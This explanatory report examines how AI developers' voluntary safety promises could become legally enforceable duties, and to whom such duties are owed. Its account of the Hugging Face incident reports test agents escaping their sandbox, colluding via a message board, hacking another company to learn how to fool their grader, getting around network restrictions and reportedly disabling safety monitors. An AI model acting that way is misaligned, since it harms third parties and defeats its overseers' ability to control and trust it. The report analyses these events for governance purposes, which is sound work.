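# Enforceable public safety duties for AI developers, and whether they remove unaccountable power or move it

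## What AI developers have promised, and why promises came to seem insufficient

An enforceable safety duty is a requirement that a court or an official can hold a company to, whether or not the company still agrees with it. For most of their short history, the firms that build the most powerful AI systems have had few such duties written with AI in mind. Instead, they publicly promised to test their models for dangerous abilities and guard them against theft, and several said they would stop work if their safeguards could not keep up with the dangers. These promises are usually called voluntary commitments because no law required them, and a company that dropped one risked little more than bad press. In 2025 and 2026, American legislators, attorneys general and campaign groups began trying to establish firmer requirements.

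People in the field call these firms frontier developers, meaning companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can draft a contract, write software or operate a computer for someone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper with contributors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defined a frontier model as a highly capable general model that could have abilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes models not yet shown to be dangerous because nobody can reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a definition that required proof of danger would apply too late. The paper conceded that its definition was too loose for a regulator to use, and statutes have since relied on the computing power used in training and the company's revenue, both of which can be measured.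 The paper also called self-regulation an important first step that was unlikely to be enough.

### The rounds of promises

The paper appeared in July 2023, the same month that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test models before release with outside help, protect them from theft and share what they learned about risks. That October, before an AI safety summit in Britain, OpenAI (2023) described its progress on those commitments and said it was developing a "Preparedness Framework" for the most serious dangers. Anthropic had published a similar document a month earlier, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that month, sixteen companies promised to publish such frameworks, to state what level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its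 risks below that level. The newest promises, made in the White House Accord of September 2026, are also voluntary.

A safety framework is a published document in which a developer says which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's framework defines a level of hacking ability called Critical. On August 7, 2026, the company concluded that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached that level. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it therefore required its strictest security for work on Astra, and monitoring whenever the model used software tools. This is roughly how a framework should work, but OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests, judged the result and chosen the safeguards, and in the same post it announced that it would revise the framework.

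In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The older framework still covers practices that no law requires, which a company can drop when it likes.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their most demanding promise, which was to pause development if they came near certain red lines. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, so it is hardly neutral, but the companies' frameworks are public and anyone can compare the old versions with the new.

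This can happen without bad faith. A company that stops while its rivals carry on loses money and talent, and someone else may build the dangerous model a few months later anyway. OpenAI's leaders have made a similar argument. The Greek trade outlet InfoCom, in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), summarized a proposal by Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, for safety standards that all developers would share. Altman and Brockman argue, in part, that OpenAI has had to make costly safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories hold themselves to anything comparable. If that is right, companies are least likely to keep a voluntary promise when doing so is expensive, which is also when the promise matters.

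### The Hugging Face incident

Until the summer of 2026 much of this was an argument about hypothetical harm. Then OpenAI's models broke into another company.

The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, a model must break into a piece of software and bring back a string of data as proof. When it disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that, to find the upper limit of the models' ability, it had run the test without the filters that keep its public products from helping with attacks. The models worked as agents, meaning running copies of a model that use software tools to carry out a task step by step. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, in a closed environment with no access to the open internet.

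The isolation failed. On July 8 OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, and some of them, often those given unsolvable tasks, found ways to leave messages for one another and then to reach the internet. OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research to study the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents were on the main message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents found the board, noted in their reasoning that what they saw there was unethical, and left.

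OpenAI's first explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face was wrong, or at least incomplete. In July it said that they had been after the test's solutions. METR found that within hours of meeting on the board, the agents could already produce the right answer to any task without solving it. Their logged reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check how they had got the answer, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check, so the hundreds of agents that broke into the company gained nothing from it, not even a better score.

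Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on July 16, 2026, reported unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with the public models and datasets, and it was still working out whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. OpenAI later added that the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. They had also used four accounts on four other services and taken control of part of OpenAI's research network, but OpenAI's customers lost no data.

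Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police without knowing whose models were responsible. It tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material, so it used a freely available model on its own machines instead. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were responsible. The day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe, according to the Fortune reporter Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on July 19 led to an investigation, and on July 21 OpenAI told the public that the attack had come from its own test. KQED pointed out that California's new AI law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

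The most damaging details are in OpenAI's own later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what the messages meant, and the tests resumed. The company also concedes that it had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but was not running it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI used such monitoring elsewhere and was free to leave it off for these tests.

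### Restraint without compulsion

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 incidents involving its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that two incidents the company rated critical became public only months after they happened. OpenAI also paused its own work twice. In the summer it stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. After an agent got around its network restrictions on September 20, the company halted training and testing of its most capable models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives October 1 as the date that halt ended.

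Those pauses are evidence that promises have some worth. No regulator ordered them, and they set OpenAI back against its competitors. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. President Trump has urged the industry to police itself, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*, and a defender of that view could reasonably cite OpenAI's conduct since August.

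OpenAI chose when each pause began, what it covered and when it ended, and outsiders could not require anything different. In August the company wrote that when its monitors raise a highest-priority alert, staff should halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In the September incident the automatic shutoff failed, and staff stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*. Perhaps that alert ranked lower and the 30-minute rule did not apply, but outsiders cannot easily tell and had no right to an answer.

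On September 12 Altman also pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four respected groups, giving them access to some internal resources depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) welcomed the agreements, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to sign them, but judged that they fell short of the pledge. That assessment seems right, because the pledge led to real outside access but OpenAI decided how much to give.

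OpenAI may be unusual only in how much it has disclosed. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had incidents of its own, blamed them on the same kind of training, and built a similar monitoring tool. When KQED wrote about the Hugging Face attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly admitted to losing control of a model in testing. The others may have had better safeguards, or they may have had incidents they didn't disclose.

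### Two questions, and the law they depend on

Altman and Brockman's proposal for shared limits leaves open how anyone would enforce them and what part governments would play. The rest of this report is about whether promises like these can become duties that someone other than the company enforces and, if so, whether that would reduce unaccountable power or only move it to different people.

At present, the developer decides whether a model is too dangerous to train or release, and the public cannot vote the developer out or overrule it. A binding duty gives part of that decision to a regulator, a judge or an auditor. If the public cannot hold them accountable either, it may have gained little.

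One legal distinction that matters to both questions is between criminal and civil law. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes someone for an offense, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a prison sentence. In a civil case, one party sues another for money or a court order, and usually has to show only that its claims are more likely true than not. Governments can also bring civil cases, as California did in November 2026 when its attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

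The same event can raise both criminal and civil questions. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face the way OpenAI's agents did, people would call it espionage and a likely violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. But that law is aimed at people who break into computers intentionally, and no person at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so a prosecutor would have a hard time applying it. A civil claim can often succeed without proof that anyone meant harm.

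The other distinction is where a rule comes from. A legislature passes a statute, such as California's law on frontier AI. Courts develop judge-made law, which lawyers call common law, case by case, and later courts follow it. Much of negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, developed this way. A statute can specify in advance exactly what a company must publish or report, but it may not cover an event that its drafters did not foresee. Judge-made rules are broad enough to cover such events, but a company may not learn what they required of it until a court decides a case after the damage is done.

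The two often mix in a single case. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's suit accuses OpenAI of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The suit also accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which means unreasonably interfering with a right the whole public shares, such as safety. English judges developed public nuisance law over centuries, mostly in disputes over things like blocked roads and fouled rivers, and California's legislature later wrote it into the state's code.

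## How a public promise becomes a legal duty

A voluntary commitment becomes a legal duty when someone outside the company, such as an official or an injured person, can sue over a breach and win money or a court order. A company may sincerely mean a promise that no court would enforce. American law can enforce voluntary promises through its rules on contracts, reliance, deception and negligence. Each has conditions, and most of the promises AI developers have made so far fail at least one.

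### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes its four layers of control. The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that those controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. The top layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

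These measures are sensible. For example, an internal team or an auditor might have noticed that OpenAI was not monitoring its agents' reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

The wording is much weaker than the plan. One critic used to negotiate agreements for CFIUS, the federal committee that can impose conditions on foreign investments that threaten national security. By law, those agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, the former official pointed out that the companies only "believe" that each of them "should" adopt the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words, because nobody can show that a company has broken a promise to believe something. The official found the word "will" only near the end, where the companies promise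 to hold regular meetings about standards.

The AI Accord signed by Trump and industry leaders contains a public promise. In a closing line quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signers add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", whether or not the law requires it. But the Accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, and it gives the government no new power to fine a company or block a model, according to Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’*. Trump called it "morally binding". ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, described the commitments as voluntary.

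The Accord gained deadlines on December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the signers. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim to" have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. The deadlines make the Accord easier to check, since from January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. But missing them breaks no law, and each company still hires its own auditor.

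### How well companies kept their earlier promises

The closest precedent for the Accord is the set of commitments that the Biden White House obtained in 2023. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that eventually signed. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders who report security flaws, and searched for evidence in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the roughly one in four cases where they disagreed.

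The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI did best with 83.3 percent, Anthropic got 80, and Apple, which signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3. Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who steals them has the model. The paper's abstract gives the average for weight protection as 17 percent and its results section gives 22.9, but the individual companies' scores fit only the lower figure.

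The researchers measured what companies disclosed, so their results don't show that the companies kept half their promises. A company with superb security that it kept secret would get a zero for security. Companies whose models produce no sound or images also got full marks for labeling AI-made sound and images. The more solid finding is that outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word, because most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything.

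The vague language of the promises made this worse. The companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams" and to "protecting children". Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, although Wang and colleagues note that the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A judge would find it as hard as the researchers did to say whether Meta kept that promise, and courts are reluctant to enforce a promise when they can't tell whether it was broken.

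### Contract

The most familiar way to make a promise binding is to put it in a contract. One side must accept the other's offer, the terms must be definite enough for a court to recognize a breach, and each side must give or promise something in return (consideration).

The Accord has two sides and signatures, but its reported terms oblige the government to do nothing in return. The companies arguably got a president who would hold off on regulation, and *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026) describes the Accord as an attempt to sidestep new government rules. But hoping for lighter regulation is different from bargaining for it, and no president can promise what Congress will do. Vague terms like "robust internal controls" would also make the Accord harder to enforce.

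Even a valid contract would give few outsiders a right to sue. An outsider can sue over a breach only as an intended beneficiary, someone to whom the parties meant to give a right to performance, such as the person named to receive a life insurance payout. A shop that would have gained customers from a new road cannot sue the builder for finishing late, because its benefit was incidental. When the contract is with the government, courts presume that members of the public are incidental beneficiaries, since otherwise a contractor could face claims from the entire population. A company in Hugging Face's position would therefore need clear language giving it a right to sue, and nobody has reported any in the Accord.

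The government can still make binding deals when it has the authority and something to offer. CFIUS has both, because its approval can decide whether a foreign investment goes ahead. AI developers make binding contracts too. OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators presumably allow an evaluator to complain if the company denies it promised access, and the auditors hired under the Accord will also have contracts. But the developer and the other party can agree to change these contracts without asking the public.

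### Reliance on a promise

Courts sometimes enforce a promise for which the promisor got nothing in return. This rule, called promissory estoppel, appears in the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of judge-made law. The promisor must reasonably have expected the promise to lead someone to act or refrain from acting, the promise must have had that effect, and enforcing it must be the only way to avoid injustice. In a textbook case from Missouri, a company promised a long-serving employee a pension for life. She retired because of the promise, and when the company later cut the payments, a court enforced it.

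The promise many people would most like to enforce is the Seoul pledge to stop if a model's risks could not be kept below a set limit. If a company went past its limit and the model injured someone, the injured person would have to show that they had done something differently because of the pledge. Most people have never heard of these safety frameworks, and it is hard to imagine that Hugging Face guarded its servers less well because OpenAI had published one. The companies have also openly revised their frameworks from time to time, so a court might conclude that nobody could reasonably rely on one staying the same.

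Some people may still have relied on the pledges. An employee might have turned down a better-paid job to work for a developer that promised to be careful, and could perhaps recover the lost salary. Legislators may have put off regulating because the companies seemed to be managing the problem, but if they feel misled, they can pass a law instead of suing.

### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

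Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces it for the public and does not have to show that there was a contract, that anyone relied on the promise or that the company intended to deceive. Under the test given in Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *FTC Targets Undisclosed Personalized Pricing Practices* (2026), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment and is material, meaning that it matters to consumers' choices. Private persons cannot sue under section 5, but every state has a similar law, and many of those laws let both consumers and attorneys general sue.

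The FTC often pursues companies that break privacy promises. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026), the FTC and seven states allege in a current case that the telehealth company Hims and Hers shared patients' health information with Meta, Snap and others despite assuring customers that it protected their privacy. The legal theory isn't limited to health data, and Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that the FTC can enforce the commitments in the Accord in the same way.

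The FTC could act on some broken promises more easily than others. If a company announces that it has hired an outside auditor and it hasn't, it has made a false statement of fact, and the FTC would have a straightforward case as long as customers cared. The case is harder if the company promises to hire an auditor by a certain date and misses the deadline. Failing to keep a promise doesn't prove that the promise was a lie, so the FTC would have to show that the company never meant to keep it, or that it let customers go on believing it had. The agency would also have to show that the promise was material, meaning that it was likely to affect customers' decisions. A business about to run AI agents in its own computer systems would probably want to know whether anyone audits them, though someone who uses a chatbot to plan dinner may not care.

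Deception law also protects the people who hear a company's promise, but breaking that promise may hurt others. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the harm did not depend on whether Hugging Face had read OpenAI's safety material.

The ban on unfair practices fits such events better. The Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance summarizes an unfair practice as one likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. The company need not have promised anything. But Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, has read this rule narrowly. In 2024 he opposed an order against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought the agency had not shown substantial injury. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC, under Ferguson, had canceled the order by the end of 2025.

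Ferguson has since become much more interested in AI developers. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over risks to consumers, and that the inquiry had begun that summer. It started before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to a person familiar with the case cited in The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. The inquiry also covers METR, which studied the attack.

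On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, as first reported in Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026). It requested documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which it would need to compare what a company did with what it had told customers. On October 26 the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. As of early November it had taken no formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026).

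State officials have moved faster. Eight states sued OpenAI on October 14 under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about ChatGPT's safety. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack also includes a deception claim.

If the FTC finds a violation, the company usually agrees to a consent order that imposes specific obligations, often for 20 years. Breaking the order can lead to large fines. An order requiring OpenAI to monitor its agents during every test would turn the company's current voluntary practice into a legal duty.

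Whether that happens depends on the FTC's leaders, who choose which promises to pursue. Ferguson also helps lead the task force that set the Accord's December deadlines, so he would be judging promises his own colleagues negotiated. The FTC has also used the idea of deception for different purposes. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* reports that in July the agency proposed a policy under which companies that alter their models' answers to comply with state AI laws risk deceiving consumers. Under that policy, a developer could face a federal deception case for complying with a state law.

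### Carelessness in a task taken on voluntarily

Judge-made law generally does not require people to protect strangers, but someone who volunteers to protect them may have to do it carefully. In 1955 the Supreme Court considered a case about a barge that ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The Court ruled that the Coast Guard did not have to run a lighthouse there, but once it did and sailors came to depend on the light, it had to take reasonable care to keep the lamp working or warn them that it was out.

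Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of tort law, covers harm to third parties. It applies to someone who takes on a service for another and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect third persons or their property. They are liable for physical harm caused by performing the service carelessly if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or if someone relied on them.

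Hugging Face would struggle to prove almost every element of a claim based on OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, even though OpenAI thinks the current version would have given warning of the breach. OpenAI monitors its own models for its own purposes, so it is unclear for whom it performed a service. Leaving a monitor off exposed Hugging Face to no more danger than if OpenAI had never built one. Hugging Face did not know about the monitoring and so did not rely on it. Stolen credentials and copied datasets are hardly physical harm, although an agent that shut down a hospital's equipment might cause it.

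The rule fits an outside auditor much better. An auditor performs a service for the developer, and one hired to check whether a model can hack into other systems should recognize that strangers' safety depends on the work. If the auditor carelessly approved the controls, the developer relied on that approval, and the model then injured someone, that person could have a claim against the auditor. The Accord's third layer may therefore create legal duties for the auditors even where it creates none for the companies that signed.

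### Whether enforcement teaches companies to promise less

All these routes use a company's own words against it, so its lawyers will see that it can reduce its legal risk by making fewer promises, or vaguer ones.

This already happens with climate goals. In Mondaq's *2026 Annual Report And Proxy Season*, a law firm notes that misleading climate disclosures can lead to enforcement and heavy penalties, and suggests that a company may be prudent to describe its climate plans as aspirations rather than commitments to specific results. The "should" in the Accord and the "will aim to" in the December statement would fit that advice, whether or not a lawyer suggested the wording.

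If every sentence in a safety framework could become evidence in a lawsuit, developers might write shorter frameworks, and the public could lose useful information. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which examines several forms of AI governance, finds that voluntary commitments have the weakest design, but it credits the leading developers with building more safety infrastructure than any law required, including testing programs and thresholds for dangerous abilities. Much of what outsiders know about these practices comes from documents that the companies chose to publish.

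The pledges to pause suggest that leaving promises unenforced doesn't preserve them either. No court or regulator had ever tried to enforce one, yet the Future of Life Institute found that four leading developers had weakened or abandoned theirs. Fear of future lawsuits may have sped this up, but competition is enough to explain it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when one developer lowers its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow.

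The threat of enforcement hasn't stopped companies from making promises either. The Accord's signers agreed to their December deadlines two months after the FTC confirmed its investigation. That same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia were among the companies reported to have signed the Dumfries House Principles, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. These ten principles for responsible AI development followed a meeting with King Charles III. Still, the objection is probably right that enforcement discourages precise promises. A company can sign broad principles at little legal risk, but a promise to stop training at a particular threshold is both the most useful to the public and the easiest to prove broken.

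In theory, promises and penalties can work together. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers can agree to be safe, and peers or an institution punish those who break the agreement. In every case studied, allowing these agreements encouraged the behavior that was best for the group. It also avoided a drawback of punishing all risk-taking, which is that some risks are worth taking. But these results depend on someone punishing violations and on developers preferring to sign rather than race freely. The Accord has nobody to punish violations, and the fate of the pause pledges casts doubt on whether developers would prefer to sign.

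Developers may not be free to agree among themselves to slow down. Anthropic has called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry, in a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress. But plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits against AI companies over alleged coordination to slow development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Competitors who agree to slow down can look a lot like a cartel. A company would have a much better defense if a statute required it to slow down.

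The best reply to the objection is therefore to require the precaution of every company, whether or not it has promised to take it. A company then gains nothing by staying silent. Such a rule also covers companies that never promised anything; xAI, for example, was not among the 16 that signed the 2023 commitments. Statutes that oblige a developer to follow its own safety framework solve only part of the problem, because the developer can write an undemanding framework unless the statute also specifies what it must contain.

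Promises would keep some legal value under such a rule. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force, because American courts can look to them when deciding what reasonable care requires. A developer that has published a precaution in its framework will struggle to convince a judge that nobody could have thought of it. That still gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise developers to publish less, so a legislature that wants to know what developers are doing would have to require disclosure.

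But negligence law doesn't require a promise. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio receiver and its cargo was lost. Most tugboats had no receiver at the time, but the court still found a breach of duty because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo.

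## To whom a safety duty is owed

In the tugboat case, the carelessness clearly wronged the people whose cargo sank. A frontier developer that runs a dangerous test carelessly might endanger millions of people but harm only one company, or nobody. Which of them can complain depends on to whom the developer owed a duty of care.

### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld showed that the word "right" covers four different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) defines each of them. One person has a claim that another do something if and only if the other owes that person a duty to do it. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes her a duty to pay them. A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is only the absence of a duty. Someone who finds a shell on a beach is at liberty to pick it up because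 she has no duty to leave it there.

A power is the ability to change rights and duties, one's own or someone else's. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a new duty. A person has an immunity when others lack the power to change that person's rights or duties. Congress cannot give Americans a duty to kneel before a cross, so they have an immunity against such a law.

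Each of the four has a counterpart in some other party:

| One party has | The other party has | Example |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Hugging Face has a claim that other companies stay out of its servers |
| a liberty | no claim | Where no law requires it, a developer may keep its test results secret |
| a power | a liability, meaning exposure to the change | Hugging Face can permit a security firm to attack its servers as a test |
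| an immunity | no power | A developer cannot repeal a statute that protects the public from it |

In Hohfeld's terms, a company that publishes a voluntary safety framework and remains free to revise it keeps the power to cancel its own duties. A law that binds the company takes that power away, but somebody else may still be able to excuse the company, such as an official who can grant an exemption or a victim who can drop a claim.

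### What makes a duty someone's own

People owe some duties to nobody in particular. A rich person who gives nothing to charity may act wrongly without wronging any specific poor person. *Why Obligations Can't Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* calls such duties "obligations period". A directed duty is owed to a particular person, and breaching it wrongs that person. *Directed Duties* (May, 2015) uses "direction problem" for the question of what makes a duty owed to one party and not another.

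Interest theorists answer that the duty protects that party's interests. In Joseph Raz's version, a person has a right when some aspect of their well-being is reason enough, other things being equal, to hold someone else to a duty. The theory needs a limit like this because people benefit from many duties that nobody owes them. A man whose wife holds the winning lottery ticket benefits if the lottery pays, but the lottery owes the money to her.

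Will theorists identify the right-holder by who controls the duty. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called a right-holder "a small scale sovereign", because she can insist on the duty or waive it. This works well for promises and property but badly for babies and people in comas, who cannot waive anything yet surely have a right not to be tortured. The theory also leaves no room for rights that nobody can waive, such as the right not to be enslaved. May concludes that neither theory can be dismissed out of hand, but that both face serious difficulties, as does a third theory, which holds that the right-holder is whoever has the authority to demand performance.

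The two main theories treat a duty to "the public" very differently. A resident of Fresno cannot release OpenAI from a California safety statute, so on the will theory she has no right under that statute unless it lets her enforce it. If anyone has the right, it is the attorney general, who can decide whether to sue and on what terms to settle. This is odd because the legislature did not pass the law to protect the attorney general.

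Under the interest theory, a safety duty can be owed to the resident after all, but this depends on the version of the theory. Suppose a precaution costs a developer $10 million and spares each of 300 million people a tiny chance of injury. No single person's interest seems strong enough to justify the expense, so on Raz's test the developer may owe the precaution to none of them individually, even though their interests together easily justify it. Matthew Kramer's version requires only that the duty do something for a person that would typically be in the interests of someone like them, and each of the 300 million would meet that requirement.

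The interest theory seems the better guide for safety duties. If a careless AI test shuts down a hospital ventilator, a two-year-old who depends on it has as good a complaint as anyone, even though she can't waive the duty.

### The public as many people and as one body

"The public" can mean many separate people or a single political community. OpenAI's agreements with its outside evaluators create ordinary directed duties to those evaluators. OpenAI also owes each member of the public a separate duty not to break into their computers. If its agents break into one company's computers, they violate only that company's claim. A duty to file a safety report with a state agency, by contrast, is owed to the community as a body, so a developer that fails to file has not violated any individual resident's claim.

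Asking who could excuse the developer from a duty is a practical way to tell these duties apart. Hugging Face can invite a company to attack its servers without asking anyone else's permission, but it cannot excuse that company from reporting to the state.

### Mrs. Palsgraf and the two views of tort

American law students study this problem through a railway accident. Two guards were helping a man onto a moving train when they knocked a small parcel wrapped in newspaper from his arms. It contained fireworks, which exploded, and the shock toppled some scales at the other end of the platform. The scales injured Helen Palsgraf, who was waiting for a train. She sued the railroad, and in 1928 New York's highest court ruled against her by four votes to three.

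Cardozo (1928), in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad Company*, reasoned for the majority that the guards might have wronged the man with the parcel but had not wronged Mrs. Palsgraf, because nothing about the parcel suggested danger to someone so far away. He called negligence "a term of relation". Mrs. Palsgraf had to show a breach of a duty owed to her, and could not sue as "the vicarious beneficiary of a breach of duty to another". In dissent, Judge Andrews described due care as a duty "to protect society from unnecessary danger, not to protect A, B or C alone". On his view, carelessness wrongs anyone it actually injures, up to a cut-off point that he admitted judges choose by "practical politics" rather than logic.

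The legal scholars John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky take Cardozo's side in their general account of tort law, which they call civil recourse theory. They argue that a tort is always a wrong to a particular person, and that the law responds by letting that person seek redress from the wrongdoer in court. The victim gains what Hohfeld called a power, and she can decide whether to sue, settle or do nothing.

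Legal economists such as Guido Calabresi and Richard Posner see tort law mainly as a way of making carelessness expensive. Companies that expect to pay for accidents will take precautions that cost less than the accidents would. The victim matters because she has a motive to sue and knows what happened to her. If a fine paid to the state produced the same precautions more cheaply, this view would give no reason to prefer her lawsuit. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) largely treat tort this way, as one incentive among several. They recommend regulation alongside it, partly because harms spread across many victims are hard to litigate.

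The relational view better explains what courts do, including why damages go to the victim and why Mrs. Palsgraf got none. But legislators worried about AI mostly want fewer disasters, and the economic view suits that aim better.

### Whom the Hugging Face attack wronged

Hugging Face could easily show that it was owed a duty. OpenAI's agents took credentials and moved through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters, and the company had to rebuild the compromised machines. Cardozo's rule, which defeated Mrs. Palsgraf's claim, would not defeat this one. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even if it doesn't know their names. Two years before the attack, they described a hypothetical developer whose model writes a computer worm during a test, which then escapes and damages machines around the world.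 The danger of a hacking test run without the usual filters is easy to foresee, unlike that of the newspaper-wrapped parcel that exploded in Mrs. Palsgraf's case.

In *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, Forlini (2026) notes that the law is unclear on whether such AI agents are separate entities or extensions of the company. Hugging Face could complain in either case, because OpenAI's staff set up the test and decided how to monitor it.

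The agents also wronged at least one lesser-known party, a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the agents launched the attack from computing space the customer rented. The customer had left an entry point unsecured, but that did not give the agents permission to use it. Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised, so its position is more like that of a landlord after a burglary in a tenant's flat.

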